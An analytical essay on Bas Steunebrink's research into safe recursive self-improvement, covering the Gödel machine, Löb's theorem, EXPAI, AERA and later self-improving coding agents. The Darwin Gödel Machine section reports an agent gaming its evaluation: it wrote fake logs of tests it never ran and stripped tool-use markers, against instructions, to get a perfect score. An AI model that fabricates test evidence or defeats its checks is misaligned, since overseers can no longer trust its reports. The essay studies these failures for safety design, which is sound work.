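# Bas Steunebrink on experience-based recursive self-improvement and the safe growth of AI

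## Steunebrink's career and his case against relying on proof

Bas Steunebrink is a computer scientist who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take on a broad range of tasks, including new ones. His work on AI safety concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses what it already knows to make increasingly better changes to itself. Researchers who studied such systems had mostly asked whether a machine could prove that a change to its own code was beneficial and safe before making it. Steunebrink spent several years trying to build a machine that works this way. Then, in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), he, Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA argued that designers could not rely so heavily on proof and should attend to how a system grows, what people teach it and how they test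 it.

In his lecture slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber credits the mathematician I. J. Good with informal remarks in 1965 about recursive self-improvement leading to an "intelligence explosion", and dates his own first concrete design to his 1987 diploma thesis. Safety researchers worry partly that, if each improvement makes the next one easier, a system's abilities could grow faster than people can check them. They also worry that a mistake in the part of the system that judges changes will affect every later change. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an October 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the goal as "stable self-modification", in which the agent becomes more capable while keeping the same ends and the same limits on its behaviour. Steunebrink pointed to more immediate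 dangers. An agent that rewrites its own running software may permanently disable itself, and one that builds a successor may produce something flawed, powerful and impossible to halt.

In 2016, Steunebrink and his co-authors defined recursive self-improvement as flexible and scalable lifelong learning. This is more modest than Good's intelligence explosion, because a system could meet the definition while improving quite slowly.

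In his Utrecht doctoral dissertation, *The logical structure of emotions* (2010), Steunebrink translated a psychological theory of emotion into a formal language for specifying artificial agents. Emotions interested him as heuristics that direct attention to what matters and cut off unpromising lines of reasoning, which any agent with limited time and computing power has to do somehow. He continued to study agents with limited resources as a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, where a paper arguing that such agents will naturally strive to be effective, efficient and curious won the Kurzweil Prize for best AGI idea in 2013. He also worked there on AERA, the system he later offered as a proof of concept for growing an AI, and received a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

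He later co-founded the company NNAISENSE. An undated speaker biography for a webinar, apparently from 2022, lists him as its director of artificial general intelligence. *The Holon System* (2022), an extended abstract by Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel about a system for industrial automation, instead gives his affiliation as "General Systems Theory". No publication or post of his from after 2022 has been found.

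### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only if it first proves the rewrite beneficial. The program has a solver, which can be any routine that does useful work, such as a learning program that collects rewards from its environment. A searcher runs alongside the solver and looks for improvements to the whole program, including the searcher itself. A scheduler divides processor time between the two, and the searcher may rewrite the scheduler too.

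The designers supply a set of axioms. According to Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, these describe how the hardware behaves, the code the machine starts with, what is known about the environment (in probabilities, if necessary), and a utility function. The utility function assigns a number to the machine's prospects, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, taking into account the resources that computation uses.

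The searcher then looks for a small program, called switchprog, that would carry out a rewrite, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), a chapter by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, spells out what the proof must establish. In simplified notation:

u₀(s; wait until time t, then run switchprog) > u₀(s; carry on as before)

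Here s is an expected future state of the machine and u₀ is the expected future utility, measured by the original utility function. To calculate it, the machine works forward one instruction at a time:

u₀(s; c) = expected value of [ r₀(s, env) + u₀(s′; c′) ]

Here c is the instructions still to run, r₀ is the reward in the present state given an environment env, and s′ and c′ are the state and the remaining instructions after the next step. The expectation is over every environment the machine treats as possible and every result the next instruction might have. The machine runs switchprog only when the searcher has proved the inequality.

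"Carry on as before" includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls a rewrite with such a proof globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber insist that the machine judge rewrites by its original utility function, which the zero marks. If it instead used the function that a rewrite would install, it could approve a change that swapped its goal for an easier one.

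Schmidhuber concedes a limit that follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. It must also ignore those whose proofs it lacks the time or memory to find. Schmidhuber does not think this should trouble anyone, since humans could not do much in such cases either. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. Engineers routinely adopt unproved changes because they did well in trials, and Steunebrink's later proposal builds on that practice.

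### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber began with *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and followed it with the 2012 chapter. The implementations form a family because a searcher can work in either direction. It can start from a candidate rewrite, copy the machine's current state into a sandbox, and try to determine whether the inequality holds before time t. Or it can start from the axioms and derive theorems until one matches the inequality. It can also combine the two approaches.

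Much of the 2012 chapter is about the more basic question of how a running program can inspect and alter itself at all. The program needs access to the current values of its variables and to its continuation, a record of what it is about to do next. In the classical model, called a "reflective tower", one interpreter runs the program, a second interpreter runs the first, and so on without end. A program inspects its own interpreter by moving up one level. Steunebrink disliked this infinite regress because it leaves the meaning of the whole machine circular or without foundation.

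His programming system, Sleight, uses only one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. It takes a state off the stack and runs it to go up a level, and puts one on to go down. Steunebrink called this a "reflective bungalow". He credited the stack to systems from the 1980s and added very fine-grained interruption. Sleight divides its own operation into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave a program about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. A process could cripple itself this way, but it could not crash the underlying virtual machine.

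Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he considered this part of the problem solved, but the proving part remained. He was still working out how to describe Sleight's operating rules inside a program that Sleight was running, and he did not know how existing theorem provers would handle code that contained the prover and was running while the prover reasoned about it. In October 2013 he called the construction of an actual Gödel machine "ongoing work", and no full implementation is known from that year. He already doubted that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm", press run and wait. He said he was hedging his bets between AERA and the Gödel machine.

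By 2016 he favored the first. That year's paper proposes experience-based AI (EXPAI), a class of systems that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep the changes that experience supports. It opens with three objections to relying on proof. They apply both to designers who would prove from outside that a system will stay benevolent and to machines that would prove things about themselves.

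### Incomplete assumptions

A proof shows that a system will do something given certain assumptions. Steunebrink and his co-authors argue that these assumptions will always be idealised, inaccurate and incomplete, because the real world is complex and partly hidden. Once the system meets a situation that nobody foresaw, they argue, its behaviour is undefined and the proof is "worthless". Suppose engineers prove that a warehouse robot never enters a forbidden area, assuming that its cameras report its position to within five centimetres. If someone knocks a camera out of line, the robot could enter the area even though the proof is still valid.

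The premises are hard to deny. A Gödel machine can represent uncertainty, since its axioms can assign probabilities to many possible environments. But somebody has to list those environments, and one that nobody thought of gets no probability.

But it doesn't follow that proofs are worthless, because how much a proof depends on the outside world varies with what it proves. For example, EXPAI requires that the system be unable to modify the routines that generate its subgoals. Proving this about the code would require assumptions about the processor and the compiler, but hardly any about the system's environment, such as a warehouse. Steunebrink and his co-authors call their approach "complementary" to proof and grant that engineers may be able to verify parts of an EXPAI system formally. They reject proof as the only foundation, because no general AI in the real world will have a full set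 of axioms for itself and its surroundings. This weaker claim is much better than the claim that proofs are worthless.

### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

The next objection applies only to machines that prove things about themselves or their offspring. It rests on a theorem of the logician Martin Löb about what a formal system can establish concerning its own proofs. Let T be a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. So T can certify that a proof of P would guarantee P only where it can prove P anyway. The derivation is short:

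1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences allows this.
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P". T can also verify its own proof of L, so it proves "T proves L". Together these yield a proof of P. All of this reasoning fits inside T, which therefore proves □L → □P.
3. By hypothesis T proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
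4. But □L → P is just what L amounts to. So T proves L, hence also □L, and from step 3 it gets P.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it must argue in general that the successor acts only on proofs in T, that whatever T proves safe is safe, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe. The second step is □P → P, for every P of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves all of those only if it also proves every action safe, including disastrous ones. So if T is sound, the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as well as it does. It can approve one that uses a weaker system, but that successor can only approve one that uses a still weaker system, and so on. A Gödel machine has the same problem when it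 considers even a slight change to its own searcher, because it must show that whatever the altered searcher proves is true.

The 2016 paper calls this loss of trust necessary, but adds in brackets that people are looking for ways round it, and cites two attempts. In a 2013 draft for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed formal agents that avoid the obstacle, though they left the case of agents that reason with probabilities largely open. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that a naive repair can let an agent put off an important task forever, and discussed partial solutions. The word "necessarily" is therefore too strong, although neither attempt provides a general fix.

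The theorem is also narrower than the objection might suggest. It prevents a system from proving in general that reasoning as strong as its own is sound. It doesn't stop human engineers working in a stronger system from proving things about the machine, or a machine from proving a particular fact about a particular successor, such as that its code never writes to a protected part of memory.

### The cost of finding good rewrites

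A machine that requires proof before it changes itself must still find something to prove. Steunebrink and his co-authors argue that this takes either very powerful axioms, which require tremendous foresight from the designers, or a search that needs so much computation that it is hopeless. They add that most researchers had skipped this problem by starting from a finished candidate and asking only whether it was safe.

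Schmidhuber's own figures partly support this. Searching through all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with their length, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings to examine. At 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ strings. His searcher instead tests short programs that generate proofs, so it can find a long but regular proof early. Even so, the methods he and Steunebrink suggest for starting the machine can carry enormous constant slowdowns. The machine may remove a slowdown once it has proved that doing so helps, but it has to find that first proof at the slow speed.

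In 2016 this was probably the most persuasive of the three objections in practice, but it has since lost a good deal of force. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The traditional comparison is the seL4 operating-system kernel, which took 20 person-years to verify. Language models make informed guesses at proofs instead of enumerating them blindly. They suit the work, as Kleppmann had explained in *Prediction* (2025), because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof, so a model that invents nonsense only has to try again.

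Finding candidate changes has also become easier. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the company's own toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and timing errors. An AI system was using formal methods to find improvements to software that AI agents run on, a job similar to that of Schmidhuber's searcher.

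It is still some way from a Gödel machine. The Claude proofs cover 239 entry points for test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they hold for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled processor and operating system. The claim that a program exits without crashing is far narrower than the claim that a new version of a learning system will earn more than the present one over its whole future in an uncertain world. Easier proof search also doesn't answer the objection about assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification firm Runtime Verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model of the environment. Steunebrink identified a similar problem ten years earlier.

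### A flawed utility function

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* also argues in a footnote that human designers are not wise enough to specify a flawlessly benevolent machine. This may be the most important doubt for safety. A system that proves each rewrite correct by its initial utility function could perfect itself in pursuit of that function, "but what if this utility function itself is flawed?" Judging every rewrite by the initial function, u₀, stops the machine from swapping its goal for an easier one, but also from accepting a better one, unless u₀ already rewards accepting corrections.

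Strictly speaking, this is an objection to fixing the goal at the start, and proof is only what makes the fixing so effective. Engineers could instead try to prove that people will always be able to revise a system's goals. EXPAI calls for goals that people can revise while the system runs, and the routines it shields from self-modification are an obvious place to attempt such a proof.

Steunebrink's later work moved in that direction. His NNAISENSE webinar promised "static guarantees" about what a system could do, meaning guarantees that hold before it runs and that human auditors can check. In 2022, he and his colleagues wrote that Holon used static analysis, a standard tool of software verification, to work out the consequences of an action in advance, and that it could combine components in ways that preserve a safety property, such as staying out of a forbidden region of a factory floor.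 Their abstract indicates what he had come to want from proof, but it reports no experiments that would show how well the system delivered it.

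## Self-modification in small steps tested by experience

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed EXPAI as an alternative to a machine that waits for proof before changing itself. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* assumes that a self-improving machine will make many changes while doing other work. Inputs keep arriving, people keep giving it tasks, and at first it knows little about its surroundings. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, quotes Steunebrink's description of systems that change themselves "without prior self-reasoning" and slowly phase in the changes that experience supports.

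### Five properties of a permitted change

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, Steunebrink (2017) said that every self-modification should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. A Gödel machine's rewrites need not have any of these properties.

Suppose a warehouse robot brakes on a wet floor and slides two metres instead of one. A fine-grained change adds one fact, that braking on a wet floor takes two metres. The change is also additive, because the robot keeps using its old rule for dry floors. A Gödel machine could instead replace its whole driving program at once, along with the searcher that found the replacement. Such a rewrite can erase the old rule and everything built on it.

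The change is tentative because the new rule has almost no influence at first, whereas a rewritten program takes control as soon as it runs. The robot rates the rule over time by checking whether it slides two metres on each later wet floor, while a Gödel machine judges a change only once, before making it. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the robot can undo the change by deleting the rule. A Gödel machine can undo a change only if it still has the old code or can rebuild it, and can prove that going back is worthwhile.

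Steunebrink called this a "backward-looking" proof of improvement, since the evidence comes from what a change has already done. But deleting a rule doesn't undo anything the robot did because of it, such as crushing a crate, so much of the scheme's safety depends on keeping new rules from guiding action too early.

### The parts of an EXPAI system

People give the system two kinds of requirements, drives and constraints. A drive is a goal, such as having crate 12 on shelf 4. A constraint describes a state of the world that the system must avoid, such as the robot touching a person. A violation occurs whenever the world enters that state, even if the system doesn't sense it. A system that stopped observing the world would never notice a violation, so Steunebrink and his co-authors require it to have a drive, which it cannot delete, to keep its knowledge of the world up to date.

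The system has to work out its own subgoals. Otherwise its designers would have to list every action in advance, and a machine that followed such a list would need no intelligence. The system finds subgoals using granules, the small pieces that hold all its knowledge. It starts with a few granules in its seed and learns the rest.

A granule can run forward from a situation to predict what comes next, for example that a robot braking now on this wet floor will stop in two metres. It can also run backward from a goal to produce a subgoal, such as starting to brake two metres before a shelf in order to stop at it. Control engineers call these a forward model and an inverse model. The system can chain granules and arrange them in levels, so that a granule about delivering crates relies on others about driving and braking.

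The controller takes a goal, runs granules backward to get subgoals, and repeats this until it reaches a command to a motor or other actuator, which the machine carries out at once. Each goal has a value, which comes from the requirements, and a confidence, which comes from the granules behind it. The controller has limited resources, so it ignores goals with low value or confidence. It follows the same procedure throughout the system's life and has "no real choices", so the system becomes more capable only by acquiring better granules.

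Three separate processes change the stock of granules, ideally all running at once:

- Adding. When a prediction fails unexpectedly, or the system reaches a goal it did not expect to reach, this process searches past inputs and events for a pattern that would explain the surprise. It can add several rival explanations together. Curiosity adds further hypotheses, such as generalisations and analogies, with goals for testing them.
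- Deleting. This process removes the granules with the worst records when their ratings fall below a threshold or memory runs short.
- Compressing. This process turns reliable, useful granules into more general ones, or compiles them into fast machine code. Steunebrink and his co-authors expect it to keep a growing system manageable and to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys an old skill.

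### The life of a granule

After the robot slides, the adding process might create two granules, one that predicts longer braking distances on wet floors and one that predicts them when the robot carries a blue crate, because it happened to be carrying one when it slid. Both start with very low confidence, and the controller only lets them make predictions.

Over the next few weeks the robot brakes with blue crates on dry floors and with red crates on wet ones. The blue-crate granule's predictions keep failing, and the deleting process removes it before it has influenced any action. Once the wet-floor granule has a good enough record of correct predictions, the controller also runs it backward, and the robot starts braking earlier on wet floors. If the owners later lay a rougher floor, the predictions fail, the granule's confidence drops and it loses its influence again.

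This trial period is the most attractive part of the design, but a granule that predicts well can still be a bad guide to action. If staff put out a yellow sign whenever the floor is wet, a granule that links the sign to wet floors would predict very well. Run backward to choose an action, it would suggest removing the sign to dry the floor. Steunebrink and his co-authors concede that learning from surprises cannot uncover hidden causes, and they rely on curiosity to find them through experiments. The robot could move the sign and see what happens, but it would then be acting to test an idea it does not yet trust, so a lot depends on whether its constraints rule out the dangerous experiments.

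Rare dangers are also a problem. A granule gains confidence through successful predictions, but a correct granule about how fires spread might go untested for years. The deleting process could remove it before it is needed.

### Why the goal-making routines stay closed

Steunebrink and his co-authors argue that letting people revise a running system's requirements makes sense only if the system cannot modify its goal-making routines. Suppose the staff forbid the robot to use a certain aisle. The new constraint affects the robot only if those routines take it into account. A robot that could edit the routines might make them ignore the constraint, and its existing drives would favor doing so if the aisle were a shortcut.

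The closed routines still work with granules that can change. A robot that has not learned to recognise a person in protective clothing could check its route against the constraint on touching people, find no conflict and drive on. Closing the routines can ensure that the system consults its requirements, but not that it understands them. Steunebrink and his co-authors also admit that careful programming cannot stop a machine from operating on its own hardware. They leave both problems to their proposed testing method.

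### The argument that EXPAI improves itself recursively

Steunebrink and his co-authors offer an eight-step argument that such a system will improve itself recursively without searching for proofs:

1. The world has regularities that a system can exploit, and it is not too deceptive or adversarial, especially while a teacher and guardian is present early on.
2. Granules are small, uniform and hierarchical, and together they determine the system's behaviour.
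3. Learning consists of adding, deleting and compressing granules.
4. Curiosity examines the granules' ratings and creates goals of its own, which the system pursues unless they conflict with goals that people set.
5. From 2 and 3, learning amounts to comprehensive self-modification throughout the system's life.
6. From 1 and 4, the system continually gathers good experience.
7. From 5 and 6, the system improves itself.
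8. The system runs continuously and always applies its best current know-how, both to human goals and to its own curiosity. It therefore improves itself recursively.

Step 1 is an assumption about the world, and steps 2 to 4 describe how designers build the system. The rest are conclusions.

Step 1's assumption of some regularity in the world is harmless, because every learner needs it. Its assumption about deception is more doubtful. Confidence grows with successful predictions, so someone who controls what the robot sees could stage a pattern until the controller relies on it, and then break it. Steunebrink and his co-authors had asked for systems that keep trying to do their job in "underspecified and adversarial circumstances", but their argument depends on circumstances not being too adversarial. This is still a far weaker assumption than a full set of axioms, and a system that has learned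 something false can later drop it. A teacher can also keep deceivers away early on, but that protection ends when the teacher leaves, and by then the system is more capable and its mistakes may matter more.

Step 8 doesn't follow from step 7. Recursive self-improvement requires increasingly better changes, and running forever doesn't guarantee them. Suppose a system gains one unit of ability in its first year, half a unit in its second, a quarter in its third, and so on. It improves every year, but its total gain never exceeds two units:

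1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Elsewhere, the paper gives a better reason to expect recursion. More accurate granules let the controller choose better subgoals. These bring more experience of what the requirements involve, which improves the granules further. This feedback is plausible, but it could weaken as the system runs out of easy patterns to find. The argument is stronger if recursive self-improvement is read more modestly, as lifelong learning.

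A plateau seems more likely because the learning procedure never changes. Better granules can lead to better experiments, but they cannot improve the method that turns surprises into new granules. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) adopt a classification in which weak self-improvement works within a fixed method and brings diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement makes the system better at improving. EXPAI, unlike a Gödel machine, looks closer to the weak kind. Keeping the method fixed helps safety because a learned mistake cannot corrupt the procedure that judges later changes. However, any flaw the designers left in that procedure also stays until they repair it.

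### Changes that are harmless only on their own

Steunebrink and his co-authors argue that new granules are safe without a proof because they are small, start with low confidence and record patterns that the system has actually observed. These reasons apply to each granule separately. A robot could learn that a crate will hold a fire door open, and also that the route through that door is shorter. Each is true and harmless by itself, but together they would lead the robot to plan to leave the fire door open all day.

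Rating each granule separately won't reveal such problems, and testing every combination is impractical. A system with 1,000 granules has 499,500 pairs and far more chains of three or four.

The design handles part of this well. Before the system commits to a subgoal, it must simulate the effects and check them for conflicts with its requirements and with goals it has already adopted. It therefore examines each combination when it is about to use it, and doesn't need to test every combination beforehand. But the simulation relies on the same granules, so if the robot doesn't know that an open fire door lets smoke through, the simulation won't include any smoke.

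Steunebrink and his co-authors also distinguish two kinds of integrity. A change has epistemological integrity if it does not break the system's existing useful knowledge and skills. It has action integrity if the abilities it adds do not lead the system to violate constraints. They say their argument so far concerns the first, and they turn to testing for the second. This division of labour is reasonable, but it undercuts the claim in their abstract that EXPAI "trivializes" the search for beneficial and safe self-modifications. Small, tentative changes mostly protect what the system knows. Even that protection is incomplete, because their reasons cover only added granules. Deletion can lose a rare but vital fact, and compression can lose an exception to a rule.

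### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Nine years later, in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-improving system that replaced proof with testing, but at a much coarser scale. They started with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model that never changed and Python code that gave the model tools for running commands and editing files. The agent could rewrite this code.

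The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only the original. In each round it picks a parent, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and gives the most promising agents a longer test. It discards agents that no longer work, but keeps weak ones that can still edit code in the archive as possible parents.

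After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements from the SWE-bench run also carried over to Polyglot, where the best agent from that run scored 28.9% without having practised on it.

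Two comparisons bear on Steunebrink's argument. When the developers had the original agent make all the changes, so that the modifier never improved, progress slowed after early gains. This supports the worry about a fixed learning procedure, though it comes from a very different kind of system. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest working agent, a bad change made later progress harder. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents. An EXPAI system that deletes weak granules could similarly lose a granule that would become useful only once the system had learned another.

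The developers also caught an agent gaming its evaluation. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the language model sometimes wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The log became part of its context, and the model later treated its code as tested. The developers set up a new run to fix this. Their software added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool, and a checking function gave a low score if those markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the function had none to detect. Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking function from the agents, and they report that such gaming was more common when they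 left it visible.

| | EXPAI | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of change | One granule | A new version of the agent's code |
| Evidence | Successful predictions | Scores on programming tasks |
| Place of trial | The running system, where new granules only predict | A sandbox, separate from real use |
| Parts that never change | Controller, learning processes, goal-making routines | Language model, archive rules, choice of parents |

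The whole-agent test has the clear advantage of measuring how all the changes work together, at least on the benchmark's tasks. But it is hard to tell from a single score which part of a rewrite helped, or whether the rewrite did harm that the benchmark doesn't measure. The marker case also gives some support to Steunebrink's decision to put certain routines out of reach. The agent could not edit the checking function, but it could edit the code that produced the evidence, whereas a granule cannot edit the record of its own predictions. An EXPAI system might still inflate its ratings by staying where everything is easy to predict, though curiosity is supposed to counter that.

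### Self-improvement in 2026

Researchers now mostly pursue self-improvement through testing. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard while people audit the results. Improvement tends to be strongest where the standard is hardest to game. Formal proof checkers are the hardest to game, followed by program tests, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. EXPAI's ratings would probably rank near program tests, because each prediction is tested against what happens, but only in situations the system encounters.

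Skill libraries are the closest current equivalent to granules. They are collections of short written procedures, usually with code, that an agent builds up as it works. Such small, removable additions are not automatically useful. On one benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. Newer methods try to close this gap by testing and revising the skills.

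Some systems go further than EXPAI allows. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. AI companies also use agents to help build their next models. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (November 2026) describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a fully automated version of this process, a much stricter sense than Steunebrink's.

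Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a separate survey with the same main title, concluded in September that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Studies had not yet established that improvement reliably accelerates. Wen names interactions between updates as a central constraint. This difficulty also arises when EXPAI rates its granules one by one.

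## AERA, the working system behind the proposal

When Steunebrink and his co-authors proposed EXPAI, a program called AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) already worked in roughly this way. Nivel, Thórisson, Steunebrink and ten others had described it in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a technical report whose title Steunebrink later reused for his talk. Eric Nivel, the report's first author, had a larger part in AERA than Steunebrink did. OpenAERA's project page, *Welcome to AERA*, credits Nivel and Thórisson with conceiving and designing it, in collaboration with IDSIA and other institutions. The European Union funded the early work from 2009 to 2012 under HUMANOBS, a project on machines that learn social skills by watching people. *Bounded Seed-AGI*, a 2014 conference paper, also presented the system.

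AERA consists of a memory and an executive. The memory holds observations, goals, predictions and models, which EXPAI calls granules. The executive is a fixed program that runs the models, and a deployed system could have thousands of them.

A new AERA system starts from a seed of drives and a few models. A drive such as "keep operating successfully" is too abstract for any sensor to detect, so the programmer writes a top-level model that links it to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. AERA then learns better ways of getting the reward. More learning won't fix a reward that is a poor sign of success.

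### Three limits on its autonomy

Nivel and colleagues claim only "bounded autonomy" for AERA. Its designers set its mission through the goals it must achieve and the constraints it must respect. Its architecture prevents it from rewriting certain parts of itself, above all those that manage its motivations. Like any physical system, it also has limited time, memory, input and knowledge.

These differ greatly as safety measures. The mission protects people only if AERA's models can predict when an action would violate a constraint. Scarce resources are barely a safeguard, because the limit loosens whenever the owners buy faster computers or the system learns more. The ban on rewriting is the most dependable because it holds regardless of what the system has learned.

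Even the ban does not fully protect constraints. When AERA falls behind with its work, it or a second AERA system supervising it can take emergency measures, including lowering the priority of some drives. This doesn't rewrite the drives, but it can delay or cancel the subgoals that serve them. Because AERA represents a constraint as a kind of drive, an overloaded system might neglect a constraint without touching any protected code. Designers would need to exempt constraints, but the report's list of measures includes no such exemption.

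Nivel and colleagues add that outside operators cannot control such a system directly and can only give it instructions, which it evaluates using what it knows. A command to stop would then work only as well as the system understood it, so a dependable off switch would have to bypass AERA.

### How AERA learns

A model links two patterns, roughly a cause and an effect, and runs in both directions like any granule. AERA builds new models after the same surprises as EXPAI, failed predictions and unexpected successes, by the following procedure:

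1. Whenever AERA creates a goal or prediction, it also creates a small program that stores relevant inputs until the deadline.
2. If the outcome is a surprise, this program discards the inputs that existing models have already used and sorts the rest by time.
3. It pairs each remaining input with the surprising event, as a possible cause and its effect. Inputs that overlap in time can form a single, composite cause.
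4. It replaces particular values with variables and looks for simple linear equations that connect them, for example that an object's new position is its old position plus the distance moved.
5. It adds the resulting models to memory, where later predictions test them.

The third step uses the rule of thumb that earlier events cause later ones. Nivel and colleagues admit this is closer to guessing than proving, and rely on the later tests to remove bad guesses.

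In an example of how AERA generalises, a system needs a bus to Reykjavik University. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there, so the system forms the condition "yellow, number 19, any plate". A yellow 14 and a yellow 15 go elsewhere, so it also forms a condition that rules out yellow buses in general, with an exception for number 19. Further trips determine which conditions it keeps.

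### How a model gains influence

AERA gives every model a reliability score:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

The extra 1 prevents a perfect score on thin evidence. One success in one trial gives 1/2, or 0.5, while 95 successes in 100 give 95/101, or about 0.94. If AERA uses several models in a chain, it multiplies their reliabilities to get the likelihood of the resulting goal or prediction. For two models that have each succeeded 95 times in 100 and a newcomer with one success, this comes to:

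0.94 × 0.94 × 0.5 ≈ 0.44

One nearly untested model therefore halves the likelihood of the whole chain. Multiplying is accurate only if the models fail independently. If they tend to fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same camera, the chain's real chance of success is higher than the product, so the estimate is cautious.

Two thresholds control what a model may do. Below the first, it can only make silent predictions, which AERA checks but active models cannot use. Below the second, AERA deletes it. With the first threshold at 0.9, a new model would need ten straight successes to become active, since 10/11 is about 0.91, but at 0.4 it would need only one. The designers' choice of threshold could therefore make the trial period that makes EXPAI attractive long or almost nonexistent. AERA's models can also issue commands that change thresholds of this kind, so the system itself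 can alter an important safety setting.

The score reacts slowly when the world changes. A model with 95 successes in 100 would have to fail 90 times in a row before its score fell below 0.5. Nivel and colleagues noticed this problem, and AERA decides whether to switch a model on or off using a temporary score based on a fixed, smaller number of trials.

These scores also affect which goals AERA pursues. It calculates a goal's expected value by multiplying its likelihood by its urgency, which rises as the deadline approaches. Before committing to a subgoal, AERA runs a simulation to predict the effects. If it predicts that another goal would fail, it goes ahead unless that goal has the higher expected value.

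Neither urgency nor likelihood measures how bad a failure would be, so a delivery due in ten seconds could outrank a constraint that applies until the end of the shift. Designers could partly work around this through the likelihood of each drive, which they set by hand, or by repeatedly renewing a constraint with a short deadline. But the rule still trades constraints off against other goals, whereas Steunebrink later defined a constraint as a state that the system must avoid.

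### Failures too rare to notice

Suppose a robot has a model predicting that its gripper will hold a glass bottle, and the gripper drops one bottle in a hundred. The chance that it gets through 99 trials without dropping any is:

0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37

So about 37% of the time the robot would see no failure. The model would then score 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99, which is exactly how often the gripper holds. But because AERA builds models only after surprises, the robot would not have learned what makes the gripper slip, such as a wet bottle, so it could not avoid the conditions in which the next bottle falls.

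About 300 trials would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 trials would require about 30,000. The score also counts every wrong prediction equally, whether the result is a broken bottle or an injured person.

Like an EXPAI system, AERA can forget a rare danger, because its clean-up process deletes the models it has used least recently. Designers can put knowledge of dangers in the seed, but only of dangers they foresee.

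### Two experiments

Nivel and colleagues tested a demonstration version of AERA on its ability to learn conversation. Two people talked over a kind of video link, each seeing the other as an animated figure across a table of objects. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and separate programs recognised their words and analysed their tone of voice. AERA observed them until it could predict all the main types of event, then took the place of one of the people. It learned the roles of both interviewer and interviewee.

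In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres. The seed included four commands (move hand, grab, release and point), models of what these do, and the goal of pleasing the interviewer, which the designers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question. After about two and a half minutes and 17 turns of conversation, the system made no errors in either role. It had learned to grab an object before moving it, to point when saying "there", and to use "it" for an object already under discussion. It had also learned that it could get the other person to move a block by asking.

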